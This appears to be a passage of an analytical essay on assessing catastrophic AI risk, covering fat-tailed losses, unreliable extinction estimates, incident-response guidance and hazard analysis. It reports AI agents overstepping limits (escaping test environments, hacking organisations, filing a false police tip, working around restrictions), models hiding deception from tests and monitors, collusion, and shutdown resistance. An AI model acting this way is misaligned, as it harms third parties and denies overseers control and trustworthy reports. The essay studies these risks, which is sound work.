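| 2 | 2*u* | $20 million |
| 1.5 | 3*u* | $30 million |
| 1.3 | 4.3*u* | $43 million |
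| 1 or less | Infinite | No finite average |

The IT projects have an index of about 1.3. (Flyvbjerg and colleagues give 2.3, which is the exponent of the probability density and is always one higher.) Projects that cost more than double their budget should therefore cost 8.7 times their budget on average. This agrees with the overall mean, since if 11 per cent of projects average 8.7 times their budget and the rest average their budget, the mean is about 1.8.

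More data helps less than usual. Halving the typical error in an average normally takes four times as many observations, but at a tail index of 1.3 it takes about twenty times as many. The worst overrun also keeps growing as data accumulates, and should be about six times as large in a sample ten times the size.

When Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted the curve only to the more extreme overruns, starting anywhere from about 7 to 19 times the budget, the index fell below 1. They conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. This goes rather far, since the estimate relies on many fewer projects, and a sponsor would cancel a project or go bankrupt before its cost became infinite. But managers still have reason to take the practical warning seriously, because one future project may cost more than all the past overruns put together.

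Extreme overruns also make contingency reserves look inadequate. Estimates in the sample typically included a contingency of no more than 15 per cent. On the fitted curve, a reserve large enough for 95 per cent of projects would be about two and a half times the original budget, and one for 99 per cent would be more than eleven times the budget. Few boards would approve either reserve. A company can share one reserve among many projects, but a single extreme overrun could still use it up.

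### Cyber losses with the same shape

SaferAI's simulated ransomware losses were lopsided in the same way, though they came from experts' estimates rather than recorded losses. Fat tails are also plausible because companies share software and suppliers, so one weakness can affect thousands of them at once, much as one faulty component can affect a whole IT project.

An invented example shows what a fat tail would do to a FAIR estimate. Suppose a successful attack on the hospital group costs at least $0.5 million, and that the costs have the same index as the IT projects, 1.3. The median cost is then about $0.9 million and the mean about $2.2 million. Only 4 per cent of attacks cost more than $6 million, but they account for nearly half of the expected loss. An analyst who has never seen such an attack might set $6 million as the highest possible cost. The simulation would then give a mean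 of about $1.2 million, and running it more times would not correct the underestimate.

The average number of deaths from loss of control of AI is finite, because deaths cannot exceed the human population. But nearly all of that average could come from outcomes in the tail that have never happened. The estimate would then depend on theory, which may be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

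Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, examined what happens when experts calculate that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If their figure is one in a billion, that is the probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* a sound argument. With a vertical bar for "given", the full probability is:

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

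In their example, the argument looks solid and has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The first half of the formula gives about one in a billion, and the second half gives one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The total is about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

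One in 1,000 may be too low, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one and ten papers in every 1,000 if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do. They divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

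Their main test case is particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. Physicists calculated that one collider, at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York, had less than a two-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so by creating "strange matter". The calculation took about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so this flaw had not concealed a larger danger.

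*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme figure. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the Earth. Nobody could be that sure of the argument behind the number. But Mangano and Steven Giddings had also written a safety analysis with three lines of defence. The black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics suggests they cannot. If both arguments fail, cosmic rays should already have created the same black holes inside dense stars, and those black holes should have destroyed the stars, which still exist. Ord and colleagues think this structure is much stronger than a single argument, because each part covers the case where the one before it fails.

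An AI developer could apply the formula to its own agents. Suppose its tests suggest a one-in-a-million chance each year of losing control of them. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the tests are invalid, and a 1 per cent chance of losing control in that case, the risk is about one in 2,000, which is 500 times the developer's figure. More tests of the same kind would do little to lower it, since agents that recognise one test may recognise the others. Physical limits on what the agents can reach would be better, because they do not depend on the tests.

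Ord and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty could just as well lower the risk by arguing that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and plenty of room to rise. By the same reasoning, someone who is nearly certain of disaster should lower their estimate. For a middling estimate such as 10 per cent, the correction makes almost no difference. The argument is therefore a good reason to distrust confident reassurance about AI, but it doesn't support any particular high figure.

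Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take the one-in-a-billion figure at face value, the remaining 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

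The weakest part of the method is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what its value is. For the Large Hadron Collider, they set an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flawed argument. The experiment would then be acceptable only if a flaw left less than a 0.15 per cent chance of disaster, which they thought overconfident to assume without further argument. A physicist might reply that most flaws in a safety paper have no bearing on whether the Earth survives. That disagreement is about the value of P(*X* | not *A*), which the formula does not supply.

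### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is good enough to guide governments. They don't object to forecasts as academic work, and think they may help companies make their own decisions. A developer could therefore accept their argument and still put a probability in its risk register.

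Their first premise is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept, and that a number has no authority without the reasoning behind it. The 2023 paper *Big Bang, Low Bar* takes a different view of what governments can demand. It compares AI with *Challenger*, the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. When officials can't avoid a decision, doing nothing is also a decision, and they have to use whatever rough expert judgements they can get. This is a good reason not to ignore the experts, but it doesn't make their figures accurate.

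The next premise is that we cannot estimate the probability from past events. A car insurer can look at similar drivers, but extinction from AI has no comparable cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as substitutes, because neither shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that the lack of comparable cases is a matter of degree.

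They argue that theory can't supply it either. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids larger than any that people have seen hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. There are no such equations for technological progress or government. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to calculations that the risk is tiny.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects gave 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and months of argument changed few minds. Bates warns in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when estimates cover several orders of magnitude. If nine experts say one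 in 100,000 and one says 20 per cent, the average is about 2 per cent, which none of them believes. The one high estimate dominates the average, as a huge overrun dominates a project budget.

Track records can be slow to show whose estimates of rare events to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and one who never goes below 1 per cent, even for events that are far less likely. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell from their scores which was better. But the two predict different events, and only one event in 100 is rare enough for the 1 per cent floor to matter. A test of only rare events would need far fewer forecasts. If the second forecaster gave 1 per cent to 3,000 events with an average chance of half a per cent, about 15 would happen instead of the 30 predicted. That would expose a general habit of exaggeration,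 though skill at predicting bank failures or floods may not carry over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of self-selection, which may have affected Saeri and colleagues' study too. Under some scoring rules, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty, so it is safer to guess high. They mention that there are also reasons forecasters might guess too low, but leave these out of the essay because they think the burden of proof is on those who want restrictions. Someone who thinks the burden is on the companies building the AI would want to see both sets of reasons.

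Their last premise is that if officials put these numbers into a cost-benefit calculation, even a 1 per cent risk could justify stopping AI development, because billions of lives are at stake. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any risk above zero could. They compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal punishment is enough reason to believe in God. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the comparison does not fit AI, because the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. That is still true in public debate. In September 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* over a report on a departing Anthropic safety researcher who gave that figure for the next ten years. The reply answers the charge of Pascalian reasoning, but it relies on the disputed estimates as evidence.

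Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because they think restrictions would probably increase existential risk. One reader objected that someone who believes nobody can estimate the risk is in a poor position to predict that restrictions would raise it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk is high. This is the most damaging reply because it accepts nearly all of their premises. They have a strong case against treating 3 per cent, or 0.38 per cent, as a measurement, but a much weaker one for acting as though the true figure were low.

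### Their position in 2026

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for it, because it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm. They would set the standard higher still if the restriction falls on companies that did not cause the harm directly, or if a president imposes it without the normal legislative process.

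They doubt that governments could keep dangerous AI abilities out of criminals' hands for long. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, but AI models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For hospitals, this means helping them find weaknesses in their networks before criminals do, and rewarding outsiders who report those weaknesses.

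Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) went further in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and argue that resilience "must become central" to a broad range of defences, including alignment. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they expect human institutions to limit how fast society changes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their earlier work, predicts that within two to ten years AI will improve itself so fast that such limits no longer hold. It also rejects the idea that society can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority.

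Resilience suits the hospital attack well. Offline backups are worth having whether AI raises the number of attacks by 5 per cent or 500 per cent. Resilience is less suited to loss of control, because that scenario rules out recovery. Well-defended computers would make it harder for escaped agents to spread, but that helps only before control is permanently lost.

### Deciding without a single expected loss

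An organisation that distrusts its expected-loss figure can set a worst-case limit, take precautions before the evidence is in, or choose whatever works acceptably across many scenarios.

A worst-case limit restricts how much can go wrong, whatever the probability. The insurer could allow its chatbot to open no more than 100 customers' records a day. Two weeks of undetected leaks would then expose at most 1,400 people instead of 20,000. A company can also decide in advance to cancel any IT project that reaches twice its budget. Such limits cut off the fat tail, so the average becomes useful again. But they have to hold in the worst case. A cap on the number of machines that AI agents may use fails if the agents can get around it. And a rule that requires managers to prevent every imaginable disaster forbids almost any activity, which is why refinery engineers consider only "credible" disasters.

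Precaution means restricting an activity until there is evidence that it is safe. It makes most sense when the harm would be permanent and little would be lost by waiting. But sometimes a lot would be lost, and a restriction may outlast the reasons for it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the American government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals. After the government lifted the restrictions, encryption became the basis of online banking. A precaution is easier to defend if those who impose it specify what evidence would lead them to lift it.

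The third approach is to compare the options under several probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose a developer can give its agents full access to its computers, give them limited access, or not use them. Full access gains 20 points, limited access gains 12, and a catastrophe loses 10,000. Limited access is one-tenth as likely as full access to lead to a catastrophe. The table shows the expected result in points.

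| Yearly chance of catastrophe with full access | Full access | Limited access | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | −80 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | −980 | −88 | 0 |

If the developer considers only the first three rows, limited access is the robust choice even if the developer doesn't know which row is correct. It falls at most 8 points short of the best option, while full access could fall 82 points short and using no agents could fall 20 points short. Under a strict worst-case rule, the developer would still use no agents, because limited access leaves some chance of catastrophe.

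With the fourth row added, limited access could do 88 points worse than the best option, so using no agents becomes the robust choice. The method doesn't require a single probability, but someone still has to decide which probabilities are plausible enough to include, and a developer that wants to use its agents has an incentive to leave out the fourth row.

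## What do the frameworks miss when no outside attacker is involved?

A developer that compares its options under several probabilities of catastrophe still has to work out how a catastrophe might happen. Security teams usually do this by imagining an attacker, using tools such as ATT&CK and STRIDE.

Securing a system is easier when a team imagines an attacker. Criminals want something, so the team can rank weaknesses by what a criminal would gain from each. They usually start outside the network, so the team knows which boundary to watch. They also do things ordinary users don't, such as trying thousands of passwords, and the team can monitor for those.

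Many AI failures involve no attacker. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents into intentional and unintentional ones. The unintentional kinds include discrimination, user error, unauthorised decisions and "data drift", in which the world changes after a system is trained.

### Harm without an enemy

In the loss-of-control case, the agents pursue the wrong goal. Philosophers often illustrate this with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. As Kasirzadeh explains in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the worry depends on the claims that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal and that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. The paperclip maker might therefore resist shutdown without being hostile to humans.

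The nearest equivalent in security is a disloyal employee. Companies limit what their staff can access and log what they do, and both measures are useful against AI agents. But employers also know from long experience what tempts people, and they can check references and threaten prosecution. An AI developer has no comparable experience of its agents' motives, and it gave them access to its computers because their work requires it.

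Other accidents happen even though every part works as designed. In *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson calls these "system accidents" and traces them to interactions among components. Safety engineers describe a Navy pilot who, in a planned test, aimed a dummy missile at the aircraft ahead. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software fired a live missile instead.

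The insurer's chatbot could also cause a system accident. Suppose a man and his wife are on the same policy, but she has left him and registered a new address. He asks the chatbot where the insurer sent its latest letter. The identity check correctly confirms that he is named on the policy, and the database correctly returns every record under it. The chatbot then gives him her new address, even though nobody broke in and no component was faulty.

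Kasirzadeh writes mainly about "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions slowly weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor. Most writing on existential risk from AI instead describes a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a takeover.

A thought experiment set in 2040 describes such a collapse. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier germs. Constant surveillance leads citizens to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. These problems make one another worse, and eventually a shock that a healthier society could have absorbed sets off failures in the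 economy, politics and the military.

Even if every company kept an excellent risk register, the registers could miss harm that adds up across companies. An employer that replaces 200 clerks with AI would record a saving. If 1,000 employers did the same, 200,000 people would lose their jobs, but no company's register would include that total. The result would not count as a catastrophe under California's law either, because the law covers only harm from a single incident.

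The thought experiment is not evidence that such a collapse is likely. It assumes that many trends go badly at once, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would identify the point at which society becomes too fragile. But it does show that the combined risk has no owner. No single company has the data or the authority to track the totals, though a government could, as governments do for carbon emissions.

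### Incident response when the AI is the source

Officials have adapted one part of cybersecurity, incident response, to failures that involve no outside attacker. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and hacked real organisations. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents.

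The practices deal with "SI control incidents", meaning significant actions that break an operator's explicit or implicit limits without anyone's instructions. The definition excludes cases where a criminal hijacks an agent with malicious instructions, because the main cause is an attack.

The three agencies distinguish cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target, from control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions causes both, while one that makes an unauthorised payment may cause only a control incident. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident but did not.

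They arrange the practices in five stages, most of which correspond to functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF).

| Stage | What the developer does | Corresponding CSF functions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limits what agents can reach, tells them the bounds of the task and rehearses its response | Govern, Identify, Protect |
| Detect | Watches for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors work | Detect |
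| Respond | Collects evidence and stops the activity | Respond |
| Recover | Confirms that its safeguards hold before agents resume work | Recover |
| Report | Informs affected parties, the government and the public | No separate function |

Many of the recommendations carry a CSF reference code, so a security team can add them to a programme it already runs. The main change is that the agencies advise developers to assume agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses, even if nobody has asked them to.

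The guidance leaves a common scale for incident severity to future work, so a trivial breach of the rules and a permanent escape could both count as control incidents. The Recover stage assumes that the developer has stopped the agents, which is impossible in the loss-of-control case. Monitoring is also difficult in practice. The agencies advise against relying on AI monitors alone, but Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read.

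### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The model filled in the tip form and wrote "I may have information regarding this case", according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

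The tip had never reached an investigator, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October, 81 days after the event. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

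A conventional security team would have had little reason to notice the tip, because the model used a public form in the normal way. The new definition fits better but still requires judgement. Anthropic had told the model to carry out tasks on web pages, so filling in a form was arguably part of its instructions. Whether the tip was a control incident depends on whether "do not mislead the police" was an implicit limit, and whether one message marked as spam is "significant".

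Two days after informing the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the behaviour into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic found that the cases so far had "minimal real-world impact". It calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not complete a task as given.

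The Prepare stage could have prevented some of this. A Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), describes Anthropic's view that stating the permitted actions and network limits more clearly might have avoided some failures. The company also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring. This works for tests, but customers want agents that can use the internet, and they routinely give them vague instructions.

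Detection was also a problem in more serious cases. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how this led the company to review its own tests and discover that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

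That review searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

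In these cases, the Report stage partly served as the Detect stage. Anthropic began looking because a competitor had published its own failure, and it found the missing incident while preparing to share records with an outsider. This is a practical reason to report even harmless incidents. Detection through reporting is less reassuring for loss of control, because a developer that learns of an escape months later may be unable to reverse it.

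### The security mindset

The advice to expect agents to find weaknesses relates to an older dispute about whether AI developers should think like security engineers. The security expert Bruce Schneier described this way of thinking in a 2008 essay, *The Security Mindset*. His example was a toy ant farm sold without ants. Buyers mailed in a card with their address, and the company sent them a tube of live ants. Schneier saw that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card, where most people would see only a convenient service. The police tip form can be misused in the same way, because anyone can use it to send a false lead.

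Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, applied the security mindset to AI in the 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. Someone with ordinary paranoia thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one, while someone with a security mindset tries to build a system whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible, since the designer will not think of every attack. Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI needs a security mindset even if no human attacks it. A powerful system that searches for ways to achieve its goal will try options its designers never considered, so it may find their mistakes as an attacker would.

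In a 2023 reply to an interview with Yudkowsky, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope objected that machine learning is unlike computer security. Security is hard largely because intelligent people are looking for flaws, he argued, and a developer training a model faces no such opponent unless the training creates one. Assuming an adversary therefore means assuming much of what Yudkowsky needs to prove. Pope also thinks that intuitions from other kinds of engineering transfer badly, because trained networks often tolerate changes that would ruin a rocket or a conventional program.

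The 2026 incidents give each side some support. Claude did not need hostile goals to work around restrictions, and OpenAI's models found a previously unknown software flaw, so Yudkowsky's advice is sound for anyone who builds barriers around capable agents. But the incidents are poor evidence that training tends to produce hostile models. The models were trying to finish tasks people had given them, and in Anthropic's four hacking incidents they had been wrongly told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic is also changing its training to make the behaviour less likely, which a defender cannot do with outside attackers.

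Pope's objection is strongest against confident predictions of how training will turn out. It gives developers less reason to relax security, because they cannot yet verify that training has not produced a model that would work against them.

### When several layers share one hole

No single safeguard is reliable enough, so developers use several, which engineers call defence in depth. Suppose an AI developer has three layers of defence against misuse, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

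But a single cause can disable every layer at once. In the table below, each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and some of those failures come from such a shared cause.

| How often the shared cause occurs | All three layers fail | All five layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% of the time | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% of the time | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% of the time | 10% | 10% |

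If a shared cause disables all three layers 1 per cent of the time, the defence is about eleven times as likely to fail as it would be if the layers failed independently. Adding two more layers then hardly reduces the risk, although it would cut the risk a hundredfold if all the layers were independent.

The safeguards in the hospital attack fail for the same reason. The gang splits its project into harmless-looking pieces, which defeats both the model's refusals and any monitor that examines one request at a time. A check on who is paying for the account would be a better third layer than another monitor of the same kind, because it doesn't depend on what the requests look like. Anthropic's four hacking incidents also had a shared cause. One partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet.

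Extra layers can even introduce faults. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, so that one could compensate for errors in the other. All the software problems in the flight tests came from the system that managed the duplication.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared failures among methods of alignment. They chose seven methods and considered whether each might fail under seven conditions:

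- Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety, such as weaker performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more broadly.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models behave well in training but apply what they learned dangerously elsewhere.

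| Method | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, following written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a human picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
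| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A human splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

The three cheapest methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same training process. A developer that uses all three therefore has much less protection than three independent methods would give. In the loss-of-control case, agents that learn early to pretend to be aligned could defeat all three methods and representation engineering.

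Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate should expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. But dangerous generalisation could still make both fail, and nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses in theory, but companies in a race are unlikely to adopt them because of their cost. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to use them.

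The analysis is theoretical and, by its own description, exploratory. It does not estimate how often any condition will occur, so a method with two weaknesses could be more dangerous than one with six. Some of the judgements are also inconsistent. For instance, the grid lists iterated amplification as not prone to pretence or collusion, but according to the discussion it may be prone to both. The paper also leaves out monitoring and limits on access, which might fail for quite different reasons. Its most useful lesson is that developers should choose a new safeguard partly for how differently it fails from existing ones.

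### Following control instead of attackers

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), one of the techniques that Koessler and Schuett encourage AI developers to try, needs neither an attacker nor a broken part. Safety engineers use it in aviation, car-making and rail. It has four steps:

1. List the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous states of the system, that could lead to them.
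2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including the orders that go down and the information that comes back.
3. For each order, consider how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out why that might happen.

In the case of the separated couple, the hazard is that the chatbot gives personal details to someone who should not have them. Reversing the hazard gives the safety rule that the chatbot must not do this. The analysts would then consider when "show the record" is unsafe, even for a customer who passes the identity check. They might realise that two people on one policy can have separate lives, and that the chatbot has no information about this in the system.

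An order can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to an order to shut a system down.

| How the order is unsafe | The insurer's chatbot | The developer's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff treat each complaint as a one-off mistake | The monitors report nothing unusual |
| Giving it causes harm | Patients cannot get urgent approval for treatment | The agents were running another system's safety checks |
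| It comes at the wrong time | The leak has lasted two weeks | Copies are already running elsewhere |
| It lasts for the wrong time | The chatbot returns before the repair is finished | Work resumes before anyone knows the cause |

Timing may be especially hard to get right with AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points to the difference in speed between AI systems and the humans supposed to control them. An order that would arrive in time at a chemical plant could be far too late for agents that act within seconds.

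Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius then applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside a company. Some of the causes it revealed were organisational, and no catalogue of attackers' techniques would include them. For example, staff might detect a serious incident but delay the shutdown because managers want to finish urgent research, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them.

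*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts the method to both the development and the operation of AI systems, taking account of their opacity and uncertain abilities. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers the hazard that a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, which would make the system unsafe even if every safeguard worked as it did for the previous model. The resulting rule requires the developer to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

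Mylius answers the usual objection that STPA takes too much work by arguing that a company can start with its most serious hazards, and cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects in Google's services, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but the trial concerned the reliability of online services, not the behaviour of AI agents. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends that AI companies run trials to measure the costs and benefits.

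The result also depends on whose losses the analysts list. All six losses in Mylius's demonstration, including stolen research, fines and a damaged reputation, are the AI company's own, though Mylius notes that a full analysis could include other people's. A developer that listed only its own losses would leave out harm to everyone else, which is also the problem with the company risk register.

STPA is of limited help with accumulative risk. A diagram of the whole labour market would show thousands of employers making decisions and nobody with the job of limiting the total effect. Identifying that gap is useful to a government considering new powers, but the analyst cannot then examine how orders might go wrong, because nobody is in a position to give them.

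### Evident and hidden failures

The former refinery engineer whose essay MIRI published distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice during normal work, from hidden ones, which they do not. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover that the spare is flat until it is needed. In a refinery, an emergency valve meant to cut off a furnace's fuel can be stuck open for months without causing trouble. The fault becomes dangerous when the furnace malfunctions and the valve can't stop the fuel.

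A ransomware attack is an evident failure, because the gang has to announce itself to collect the ransom. The hospitals may also have a hidden failure, such as backups that nobody has tried to restore. The chatbot leak was hidden for two weeks. The agents' unintended goals are also hidden until the developer tries to shut the agents down.

Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing equipment before they need it. If a valve gets stuck once every ten years on average and staff test it once a year, each failure will go unnoticed for about half a year, so the valve will be stuck about 5 per cent of the time. With monthly tests, the figure falls to about 0.4 per cent. A developer can test its shutdown system the same way, and a hospital can test its backups.

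The calculation assumes that the valve behaves the same way in a test as in an emergency. An AI agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and training can make this worse. Developers sometimes put a model in a staged situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become more honest, or it may become better at spotting the tests and hiding its deception. The MIRI essay describes such training as a way of turning evident failures into hidden ones.

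A developer can reduce the danger by keeping some tests out of training, so that the model has had no practice at passing them. It should also interpret its incident reports carefully. If it trains its agents against every violation that its monitors catch, reported violations will probably fall whether the agents have learned to respect limits or to avoid the monitors.

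## Who decides how much risk is acceptable when there may be no recovery?

Some risk remains whatever safeguards a developer chooses, and enterprise frameworks let the organisation decide whether to accept it. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The chapter also acknowledges that residual risk directly affects users and other people and communities. In the chatbot leak, the insurer shares the loss because it has to compensate its customers. After an irreversible loss of control, the developer would lose its company, but millions of people who had no part in the decision would die.

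### A loss with a ceiling

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, and this limit affects which risks make financial sense for it. Consider a hypothetical developer worth $500 billion that could earn an extra $20 billion this year by giving its agents free access to its computers. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $100 billion. A permanent loss of control would bankrupt the developer and kill ten million people. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American agencies use to assess safety rules, those deaths amount to a loss of $100 trillion.

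| Chance of losing control this year | Developer's expected result | Everyone's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | +$19.95 billion | +$90 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | +$19.5 billion | 0 |
| 1 in 100 | +$15 billion | −$900 billion |
| 1 in 25 | 0 | −$3,900 billion |

The developer expects to gain if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 25, but the world as a whole expects to gain only if it is below one in 1,000. At one in 100, the developer's accountants could correctly recommend a plan that costs the world $900 billion on average, without being reckless or dishonest. The threat of lawsuits would not change their recommendation, because the developer cannot pay out more than the $500 billion it already stands to lose.

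Executives might reply that they would suffer too, which is a good reply if the agents would kill everyone. But if ten million of the world's eight billion people died at random, an executive's chance of dying would be one in 800, so self-interest would add little caution.

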